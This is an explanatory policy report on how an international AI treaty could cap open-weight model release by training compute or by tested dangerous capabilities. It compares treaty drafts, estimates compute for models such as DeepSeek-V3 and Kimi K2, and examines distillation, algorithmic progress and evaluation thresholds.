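# Compute-based and capability-based caps on open-weight AI release in an international treaty

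## What a cap on open-weight release is

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A cap on open-weight release, or release cap, is a rule that forbids publishing the weights of models above a stated line. In a treaty to limit the most advanced AI, states could set that line in two ways. A compute cap sets it at an amount of computation used in training. A capability cap sets it at a result in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

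### Weights, training compute and fine-tuning

The language models behind chatbots consist mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine a model's output for any given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. To train a model, a developer starts with arbitrary values, feeds the model a vast quantity of text, and runs an algorithm that gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

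"Open-weight" is a looser standard than strict "open-source" because a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data and code private. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are two well-known open-weight models of 2025.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, runs at roughly a thousand trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

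Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. It can turn a general model into a good medical assistant, but it can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Because fine-tuning changes the same weights that the original training produced, any rule that counts compute has to specify whether it counts the compute from both. Scher and colleagues define a "training run" broadly enough to include fine-tuning and set a separate, lower limit for training that starts from an existing model.

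Many people use a model by sending requests to a company's servers, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The weights stay with the company, which can log requests, refuse them, block a customer, replace the model or switch it off. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relies on that control when he proposes that states rehearse emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and gives withdrawing API access as an example. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies already monitor use for attempts to make biological weapons, but are unsure how complete the monitoring is. A company can do none of this with a downloaded model. The copy runs on the user's own machine, where nobody else sees the requests, and the user can fine-tune it freely.

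### Training caps, release caps and duties to test

Suppose a firm plans to train a model that will exceed an agreed threshold. Under a training cap, the firm breaks the rule once the training run passes the threshold, even if no one outside the firm ever uses the model. Under a release cap, the firm may train the model, use it internally and sell access through an API. It breaks the rule only if it makes the weights available for download.

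A duty to test is weaker than either kind of cap. The firm must run certain evaluations, or let an outside body run them, and report the results. It may then publish the model whatever the results are, unless another rule attaches a consequence to them. If that consequence is a ban on publishing, the duty to test becomes a capability cap.

People confuse these rules partly because all of them can use a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. Training above the threshold may be illegal, or it may only require reporting. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold to identify models that carry extra duties, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used one to trigger reporting, but neither banned training or publishing models above its threshold.

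If a treaty capped training and release at the same level, the release cap would add restrictions only on models lawfully trained above that level, either under an exception or before the training cap took effect. A real treaty would have both kinds. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above their proposed threshold by mid-2025. A release cap could also be lower than the training cap, in which case firms could build models between the two caps and rent out access to them, but not release their weights.

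### Why a joint project raises the question

Some treaty proposals reserve the most advanced training for a frontier AI programme that several states run jointly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a number of them. Under Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models above a certain amount of compute, and even the laboratory may not exceed a second, higher limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in work separate from Miotti's treaty text, propose a Multinational AGI Consortium with a similar monopoly. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks.) Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose an international joint laboratory, but they define which work is reserved for it by a judgement of "tolerable"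 risk instead of a FLOP figure.

A treaty that uses a cap to keep frontier training in one place still lets private firms train models below the cap and, unless it has a further rule, publish them. The cap therefore also determines which models can become public, whether or not its drafters considered publication. A negotiator who thinks only about training might accept a fairly high cap because they think models below it pose little danger of escaping human control. Someone worried about what a stranger might do with a downloaded copy could find the same cap too high. The level of the cap matters more if firms shut out of the frontier turn to open release.

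The joint project's own models raise a separate difficulty, because a treaty that limits only training would not stop the project from sharing their weights. An exemption from the training cap allows the project to build models more capable than any firm may build, and a participating government might want to share the weights as a public good.

### What the treaty drafts provide

Three texts show how far treaty drafting has come on these points. All of them come from researchers and advocates, not from governments.

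Miotti's treaty has two thresholds, both initially set in training compute. Above the higher one, the Moratorium Threshold, each state agrees to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems, civilian or military. The treaty contains no mention of weights or of publishing them, but on a natural reading its terms cover both, since a firm that uploads a model transfers it and anyone who downloads it possesses it. The ban on possession would extend even to copies of older models on people's own disks, which makes it wider than a release cap and surely much harder to enforce.

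Below that line and above a lower Danger Threshold, Miotti's wording narrows to "development and use". These developers must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, and his examples include information security, risk assessment, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The treaty does not specify whether the information security requirement would allow a firm in this band to publish weights. Publication is ruled out if the firm must keep its weights from outsiders permanently, but allowed if it must guard them only until it decides to release them.

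Miotti's treaty would also have states prohibit the development and use of human-level AI and other highly dangerous systems at any level of compute, but it gives no test for identifying them. Article XI lets each state add its own rules based on other criteria, such as benchmark performance or dangerous capabilities, so a state could adopt a domestic capability cap on release without breaching the treaty. The parties would negotiate to create an international agency that enforces the treaty and researches highly powerful systems. The agency may lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It is unclear whether the agency may train systems above the compute limit before then, because the general prohibition contains no exemption for it.

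Scholefield and colleagues end their review by recommending a conditional treaty with a compute threshold, whose level they leave to be decided. Above it, public bodies such as the national AI safety institutes evaluate each model during development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. Unless the evaluators are convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the states involved must ensure that development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues expressly propose no exemption for an international research institute, although several of the schemes they review include one. They do not argue the point at length.

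Their list of provisions has no clause on publishing weights either. A firm can presumably publish the weights of a model that satisfies the institutes, since nothing forbids it. If a model fails, the remedy is a pause in development, which may not stop the firm from publishing the version it already has. The proposal also requires security audits, and the reason for them is an argument against publishing weights freely. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues explain that an attacker who steals a model's weights could strip out its safety filters and fine-tune it to be more dangerous. Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same without stealing anything.

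Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose stricter limits on training than the other two and say more about open weights, but they do not cap open-weight release. Their coalition, led by the United States and China, bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which is also Miotti's starting figure. Each run in a band below the ban needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The coalition's technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities during a monitored run. It can also test finished models to help the coalition adjust its thresholds, but a model does not have to pass these tests before it is published.

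Scher and colleagues write of models that were public before the agreement that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", so the draft limits only further training on them, to a tenth of the ceiling for a new model. Small-scale fine-tuning stays legal. The agreement bans publishing prohibited research, such as new methods that would make training far more efficient, but this ban does not seem to cover weights that a developer made with approved methods. There is a hint of a capability rule for open weights in an appendix of steps for governments to take now, where Scher and colleagues suggest working with China on standards for open model weights and evaluations, with biological weapons as the example.

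MIRI's draft gives no joint project a standing exemption. The technical body may authorise training above the ceiling case by case, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and the United States and China each hold a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but sets up an international agency whose fifteen-seat council grants exemptions by a two-thirds vote. Scher and colleagues do list a globally monitored joint frontier project among the possible conditions for ending the halt and lifting restrictions.

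None of the three drafts contains a separate cap on publishing weights. Anyone who wants to examine such a cap has to construct one from the training caps in these drafts, national rules such as the AI Act, and the safety frameworks in which AI companies commit to testing.

### Two model clauses

The two clauses that follow are reconstructions of that kind. The compute cap could read:

> No Party shall publish the weights of a model whose training compute exceeds T FLOP, or permit any person or joint project under its jurisdiction to do so. Training compute includes the original training and all later training of the same weights.

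And the capability cap:

> No Party shall publish the weights of a model, or permit any person or joint project under its jurisdiction to do so, unless the treaty's technical body has tested the model to an agreed standard of elicitation and every result in the listed dangerous-capability evaluations falls below level C.

T and C stand for values that the parties would have to negotiate. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full capabilities. A capability cap needs a standard for it because any model can look harmless to testers who make little effort. "Publish" means putting the weights where anyone can download them, so both clauses still allow API access. They also allow a developer to give the weights privately to a chosen partner, which Miotti's word "transfer" would forbid. Both clauses deliberately bind a joint project, so that permission to train above a threshold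 does not include permission to publish.

The clauses differ in what they allow by default. The compute cap lets a developer publish a model until the compute count passes T, while the capability cap bars publication until the model has passed its tests. Taken literally, the capability cap would require students to submit even small models to the technical body. Drafters could reverse the burden of proof and allow publication unless tests show danger. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes an ongoing dispute about this. Luca Righetti seeks tests strong enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. The word "unless" in the capability clause reflects the second view, mainly because a mistaken release is so hard to correct.

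One argument for compute-based caps is much weaker for release than for training. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A release cap applies after training, when testers can examine the model. Someone who still prefers a compute threshold for release needs other reasons, such as the cost of testing, the difficulty of checking results across borders, or doubt that the tests detect the capabilities they are meant to detect.

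## How a cap set by training compute works

To apply a compute cap, someone has to work out how many operations went into a model before its developer publishes the weights. For a language model the usual estimate is a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

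N has to be the active parameters because many large models use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. So for DeepSeek-V3:

6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

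An official who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 6.0×10^25, eighteen times too much.

DeepSeek's figures also allow a second estimate of training compute, based on chip time. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text, took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. An H800 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so at full speed the chips could have performed about 9.5×10^24 operations. The formula's result is 35% of that, which is ordinary for a large training run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. An inspector with access to the data centre's records could make this second estimate without relying on the developer's token count.

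### What goes into the count

The calculation above covers only pre-training. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. If the chips did as many operations per hour in these stages as in pre-training, including them raises the total only slightly, to about 3.4×10^24.

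The definition of a FLOP matters more. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8 bits doesn't lower a developer's total. Miotti's 2023 treaty text defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. If officials converted in proportion to bit length, an 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of a FLOP. A run like V3's, done entirely in 8 bits, would then come to about 8×10^23 FLOP, below the 10^24 threshold for his ban. Miotti almost certainly didn't intend this, but a treaty would have to rule it out.

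A cap also has to either count or exclude the experiments that come before the final run. DeepSeek leaves them out of its figures. They can be large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs took less than half of that spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), excludes discarded trial models. Scher and colleagues include large searches for good training settings in their definition of a training run, but do not specify whether that compute is added to the final model's total. Aguirre's choice seems better for a release cap because nobody can download the discarded models, even though the developer learns from them.

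### Who counts, and when

The developer is the first to count the compute used in training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP to the treaty's technical body before the run starts, and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body can then ask for copies of the model saved during training. Aguirre would have whoever has custody of the hardware report its total computation to a national agency, and later to an international one as well. Under either arrangement, the treaty body has a compute figure by the time a firm wants to publish the model. A treaty that capped release but did not monitor training would have to start from the developer's own declaration.

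Developers usually know well in advance how much compute a training run will use. The team behind A.X K2, a model from the South Korean government's programme for national AI, had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), they calculated how many FLOP that would give them and chose the model's design to fit. A firm that hopes to publish its model can likewise plan a run that stays below a legal limit. If the run goes over, the firm loses only the right to publish the model.

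A model's compute count can keep rising after its weights are published. The model clause in the previous section counts all later training of the same weights, so someone who downloads a model trained to just under the limit T, fine-tunes it even modestly and uploads the new version could breach the limit. Developers would therefore have to publish a running total of compute alongside the weights, and drafters would probably want a small allowance for fine-tuning.

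### The lines in the treaty drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from several proposals. One is the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which would block training runs above a critical amount of compute. The table combines the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* with those in Miotti's 2023 treaty and his later ones from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan he wrote with colleagues.

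| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

"Regulated" means licensed in *A Narrow Path*, registered in Aguirre's plan, and monitored with advance approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The loosest ban threshold is a thousand times the strictest, and Miotti's own threshold rose by the same factor between 2023 and 2025. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan also limit computing speed, in FLOP/s. Aguirre applies his speed limit to running a model, which is of little use for open weights because nobody measures the computing speed of a downloaded copy.

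All these numbers are for training. Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly, but he gives no separate FLOP figure for them.

The fullest explanation of how to choose a compute threshold is MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from November 2025. According to the paper, nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that could automate AI research. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, don't settle the question. They predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, which is hard to translate into what it can do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed. MIRI also thought the best models of the time might be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule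 out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

MIRI set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars. MIRI chose the limit to allow for one to two years of better algorithms before a treaty could take effect. It calls this a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

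Practical considerations helped to set the lower figure, the monitoring line, at 10^22 FLOP, which hobbyists will not cross by accident. The largest group of chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, would need 730 days at full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. At DeepSeek's 35% of rated speed, it would take nearly six years.

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so very little of this reasoning concerns downloads. A state that worries about criminals using downloaded models needs a different argument for its limit, and the drafts don't supply one.

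### Where current open models fall

The next table applies 6ND to models whose developers have published both inputs. It also includes MIRI's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) provides the figures for the two Japanese models, which were trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) provides the figures for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

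| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 3.83 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2.4×10^23 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4×10^23 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | about 4×10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | – | about 5×10^24 |

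A.X K2 probably belongs with the larger models. If its 512 chips ran at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed for 70 days, they performed about 2.4×10^24 operations.

A release cap at 10^24 would have blocked open-weight release of all four of the larger models in the table, and a cap at 10^25 would have allowed them all. Either cap would have allowed the Japanese models, although under MIRI's draft their developers would have needed approval to train them.

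Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, is harder to classify. The company released the weights in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters, based on the release. A model with that many active parameters passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and developers rarely train a successor on less data, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and would exceed it at about 34 trillion tokens.

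A release cap of 10^27, the level in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan, would affect none of these models, so adopting it would in practice allow free release for now. Kimi K3 would need about a hundred times as much training text to reach that level.

### Arguments for and against counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute has several properties a regulator needs: it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. It is also easy to measure. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 only required multiplying two published figures. States can still disagree about how to treat number formats or discarded experiments, but they can settle such questions once, in an annex. This helps rivals avoid arguing about each model after its developer has paid to train it. MIRI adds that training with more compute costs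 more, so a compute threshold mostly affects developers with large budgets.

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination. They do not think a regulator should choose the remedy based on the compute figure alone. Governments have so far used compute in that limited way. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Biden's executive order, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP before President Trump revoked the order. A release cap based on compute goes further, because it blocks the release of any model over the threshold without further examination.

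The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere, which develops language models, draws on her paper in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*. The primer groups the objections under three headings: compute is not capability, compute is not risk, and FLOP are a flawed measure.

Considerable evidence supports the claim that training compute is not the same as capability. Better data or algorithms can make a smaller training run produce the stronger model, as MIRI concedes. After training, extra computation at run time, agent software and merging several published models can all add capability that is not counted in the training compute. Training compute can also differ between models for reasons that have little to do with capability. The smaller of the two LLM-jp-4 models has about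 a quarter of the other's total parameters, yet it used more than twice the training compute because all its parameters are active for every token.

Training compute is a poor guide to risk when a model is specialised. A model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a chatbot trained with a hundred times the compute. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. None of the treaty drafts in the table has such a threshold, though it could easily be added.

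The link between compute and capability may be weakest among the developers a release cap targets. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor". In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such companies compete by getting more out of each FLOP. A cap would give them another reason to do so, since a firm that wants to publish a model has to fit as much capability as it can under T.

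Compute seems to be a poor measure of danger, as the critics argue, but much easier to measure than danger itself, as Heim and Koessler argue. How much its inaccuracy should worry a negotiator depends partly on how quickly the relationship between compute and capability changes.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP after two years would match one trained with 9×10^24 FLOP at the start. A cap initially set too low to allow DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B would by then permit models stronger than either.

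The true rate may be much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model has already reached might fall sixtyfold each year. At that rate, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match after one year a model that needed 6×10^25 FLOP at the start, and after two years one that needed 3.6×10^27 FLOP. The two-year figure is above every ban threshold in the table of drafts.

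A single developer's figure is lower. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Kimi K3's scaling efficiency is roughly 2.5 times higher than that of Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier. This is close to the older estimate but probably does not refute the newer one, because a developer's efficiency figure usually compares training methods under controlled conditions, while a catch-up rate also reflects better data and what a developer learns from others' models. The source of the sixtyfold figure has "might" in its title, and a negotiator should treat the figure as the pessimistic end of a wide range.

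To keep the permitted level of capability constant, the line would have to fall each year by the same factor:

T(t) = T(0) / g^t

Here g is the yearly gain and t is the time in years. If T starts at 10^24 operations and g is 3, the cap falls to 1.1×10^23 after two years, which would bar both LLM-jp-4 models. If g is 60, it falls to 2.8×10^20, which a single H100 at full speed performs in a little over three days. A treaty that scheduled cuts for g = 3 when the true rate was 60 would set its cap 400 times too high after two years. If it scheduled cuts for g = 60 when the true rate was 3, it would ban many harmless models.

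Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. The drafts leave this to institutions instead of a formula. Under Miotti's draft, states would review the threshold at least once a year, and under Aguirre's, an agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If it lapses, the old threshold applies again, even though models trained below it continue to improve.

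Scher and colleagues also propose banning research that makes training more efficient, so that the cap goes out of date more slowly. A treaty that capped only release would have no such ban, and developers could quickly use each year's research to publish stronger models under the same T.

A fixed cap becomes stricter in another sense, because training budgets are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from recent trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include closed models, which a release cap would not restrict. But if open-weight developers increase their training compute in the same way, a fixed cap will block more of their models every year, even as the models it allows become more dangerous.

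### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some of the fast catch-up may come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can pick up abilities that took the teacher a lot of compute to acquire. A simple application of 6ND counts only the student's own training.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how little compute distillation can add to a model's recorded training total. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this notably improved V3's reasoning. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours in the total, or about 0.2%. At the efficiency of the main run, that is roughly 6×10^21 FLOP, below even MIRI's monitoring threshold. The total excludes the compute used to train the R1-series model.

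Drafters could count a distilled model in at least three ways. In a hypothetical example, training the student model used 10^23 FLOP, and training its teacher, which has 100 billion active parameters, used 5×10^25. The teacher generates 10 billion tokens of text to train the student. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, since no parameters change, so this step uses another 2×10^21 FLOP.

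| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.00×10^23 |
| Plus the compute used to write the training text | 1.02×10^23 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 5.0×10^25 |

The student model's total barely changes if it includes the compute used to write the text. Adding the compute used to train the teacher model multiplies the total by 500, which takes the student from well under a cap of 10^24 FLOP to far above a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

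Aguirre's rules include the compute used to train a teacher model. They define training compute as every computation that could have changed the final model's output, traced back through any AI-written material until a person has significantly changed it. Each computation counts only once, so shared ancestors do not inflate the total. According to third-party notes on Hugging Face titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of the model and then distilled them into one. Aguirre's method counts their common base once and adds the nine specialist stages, whereas adding up nine complete training totals would count the base nine times.

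Aguirre's rule causes problems for a release cap. Any student of a teacher above T also counts as above T, even a tiny model that learned only to translate recipes. If a treaty let a joint project train above the cap and offer its model through an API, no firm could publish a model trained on the project model's answers. Companies with closed models also tend to keep their training compute secret, so a student's developer might not know how much compute to add. And the public internet now contains a lot of unedited chatbot text, so a strict reading of the rule could count some large model as a teacher of almost any new model trained on ordinary web data.

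An obvious compromise is to count the teacher only when its outputs make up more than a stated share of the training. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that this would fail, because the distillation took place within a stage that used 0.2% of the chip time. It would work better to ask whether the developer used the teacher on purpose. The compute clause in the previous section, which covers only training of the same weights, would then need another sentence:

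> Training compute also includes the training compute of any model whose outputs the developer deliberately used to train the published model, with each computation counted once.

This closes most of the gap, but it gives up some of the ease of checking that made compute attractive. Multiplying two published figures would no longer be enough to show that a model was under the cap, because inspectors would also have to find out where the developer got its training text.

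## How a cap set by tested dangerous capability works

Inspectors enforce a capability cap by testing the finished model, so they don't need to know how much compute the developer used or where the training text came from. They can't stage a real attack to see how much the model helps, so they judge the danger indirectly, through a series of steps that can each introduce error. They imagine a way the harm could happen, write a threshold in words, choose a test to represent that threshold, get the best performance they can from the model, compare the score with a pass mark, and decide whether the developer may publish the model.

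### The harm scenario

A harm scenario describes an attacker, a target and a method. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the harm to expect from one kind of attack as a product:

H = N × P × h

H is the expected harm per year, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. A model adds risk if it raises N, P or h.

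One analysis divides a biological weapons attempt into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The attacker must get through all six, so the probability of success, P, is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose five stages have a 50% chance each and one, which takes skilled laboratory work, has a 1% chance. P is then 0.5^5 × 0.01, or about 0.03%. A model that makes the planning stage certain to succeed doubles P. A model that makes all five easier stages certain to succeed raises P only to 1%.

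An analyst can underestimate the risk by overlooking a route. If an attacker has two independent ways through the hardest stage, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of getting through is nearly 2%. An analyst who considers only one of them will estimate about half the true risk.

The choice of attacker also matters, because a test designed around a novice reveals little about what an expert team could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies. Magic, a small developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of compute. Other companies write only "low-skilled" or "terrorists", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open weights, have largely not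 made disclosures of this kind.

### The threshold in words

Anterola and colleagues also collected the thresholds of three leading companies. The table paraphrases them.

| Company and level | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using potentially catastrophic weapons | None |
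| Anthropic, upper (CB-2, wording of April 2026) | Significant help to stronger attackers, such as expert-backed teams, in causing damage far beyond COVID-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
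| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by harm in the world, while OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if good defences kept the expected harm low. Anthropic had an undefined cyber category in an earlier policy and dropped it in February 2026.

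The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, which all three describe as help for people with modest expertise or resources who want to make known weapons. Even so, Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anthropic also wrote that "many models already" give significant help if the upper threshold is read literally. It added that this reading misses the risks the policy is about, and that it would probably revise the text.

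Anthropic revised the upper threshold the following month. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a secondary source, the new test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic reportedly calls the change a clarification, and it may well reflect what the company always meant, but the new wording seems to describe a much more capable model than the old. A treaty would need a procedure for such changes, because a state could otherwise make a model legal to publish by clarifying the threshold's wording.

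Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

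### From words to a decision

To check whether a model has reached a threshold, testers can give it a set of questions or tasks and score it automatically, ask experts to probe it, or run an uplift trial, in which some participants use the model and others do not. Uplift trials come closest to measuring thresholds defined by whether a model helps a novice. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search.

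Those tasks still tested knowledge and did not involve anyone making a weapon. Anterola and colleagues note that most biological tests focus on planning and on the written knowledge needed for some later stages. There are no agreed tests of AI help with formulating or delivering a weapon, although these stages could have the worst consequences. A model could do well on the tests and still be of little practical use to an attacker, or it could help at a stage that nobody tested.

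The score also depends on elicitation. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a corporate network, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester will underestimate the model if they stop early, don't give it suitable tools, or mistake a refusal for an inability.

Then someone has to choose a pass mark. Testers often use human experts' scores, but must decide which experts to use and how well those experts must do. One of OpenAI's tests asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. Its expert baseline is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Using the median expert's score would lower the mark, and a model could score between the two.

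Test results also depend partly on chance. Suppose a model passes the cyber test if it never completes the simulated attack in ten runs. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of passing. With thirty runs, its chance falls to about 4%. More runs therefore make the cap stricter, even if the stated pass mark stays the same.

Companies use judgement as well as test scores to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High biological threshold, but treated the model as High as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026, from tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Zhang quotes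 Anthropic's warning in February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". He also cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

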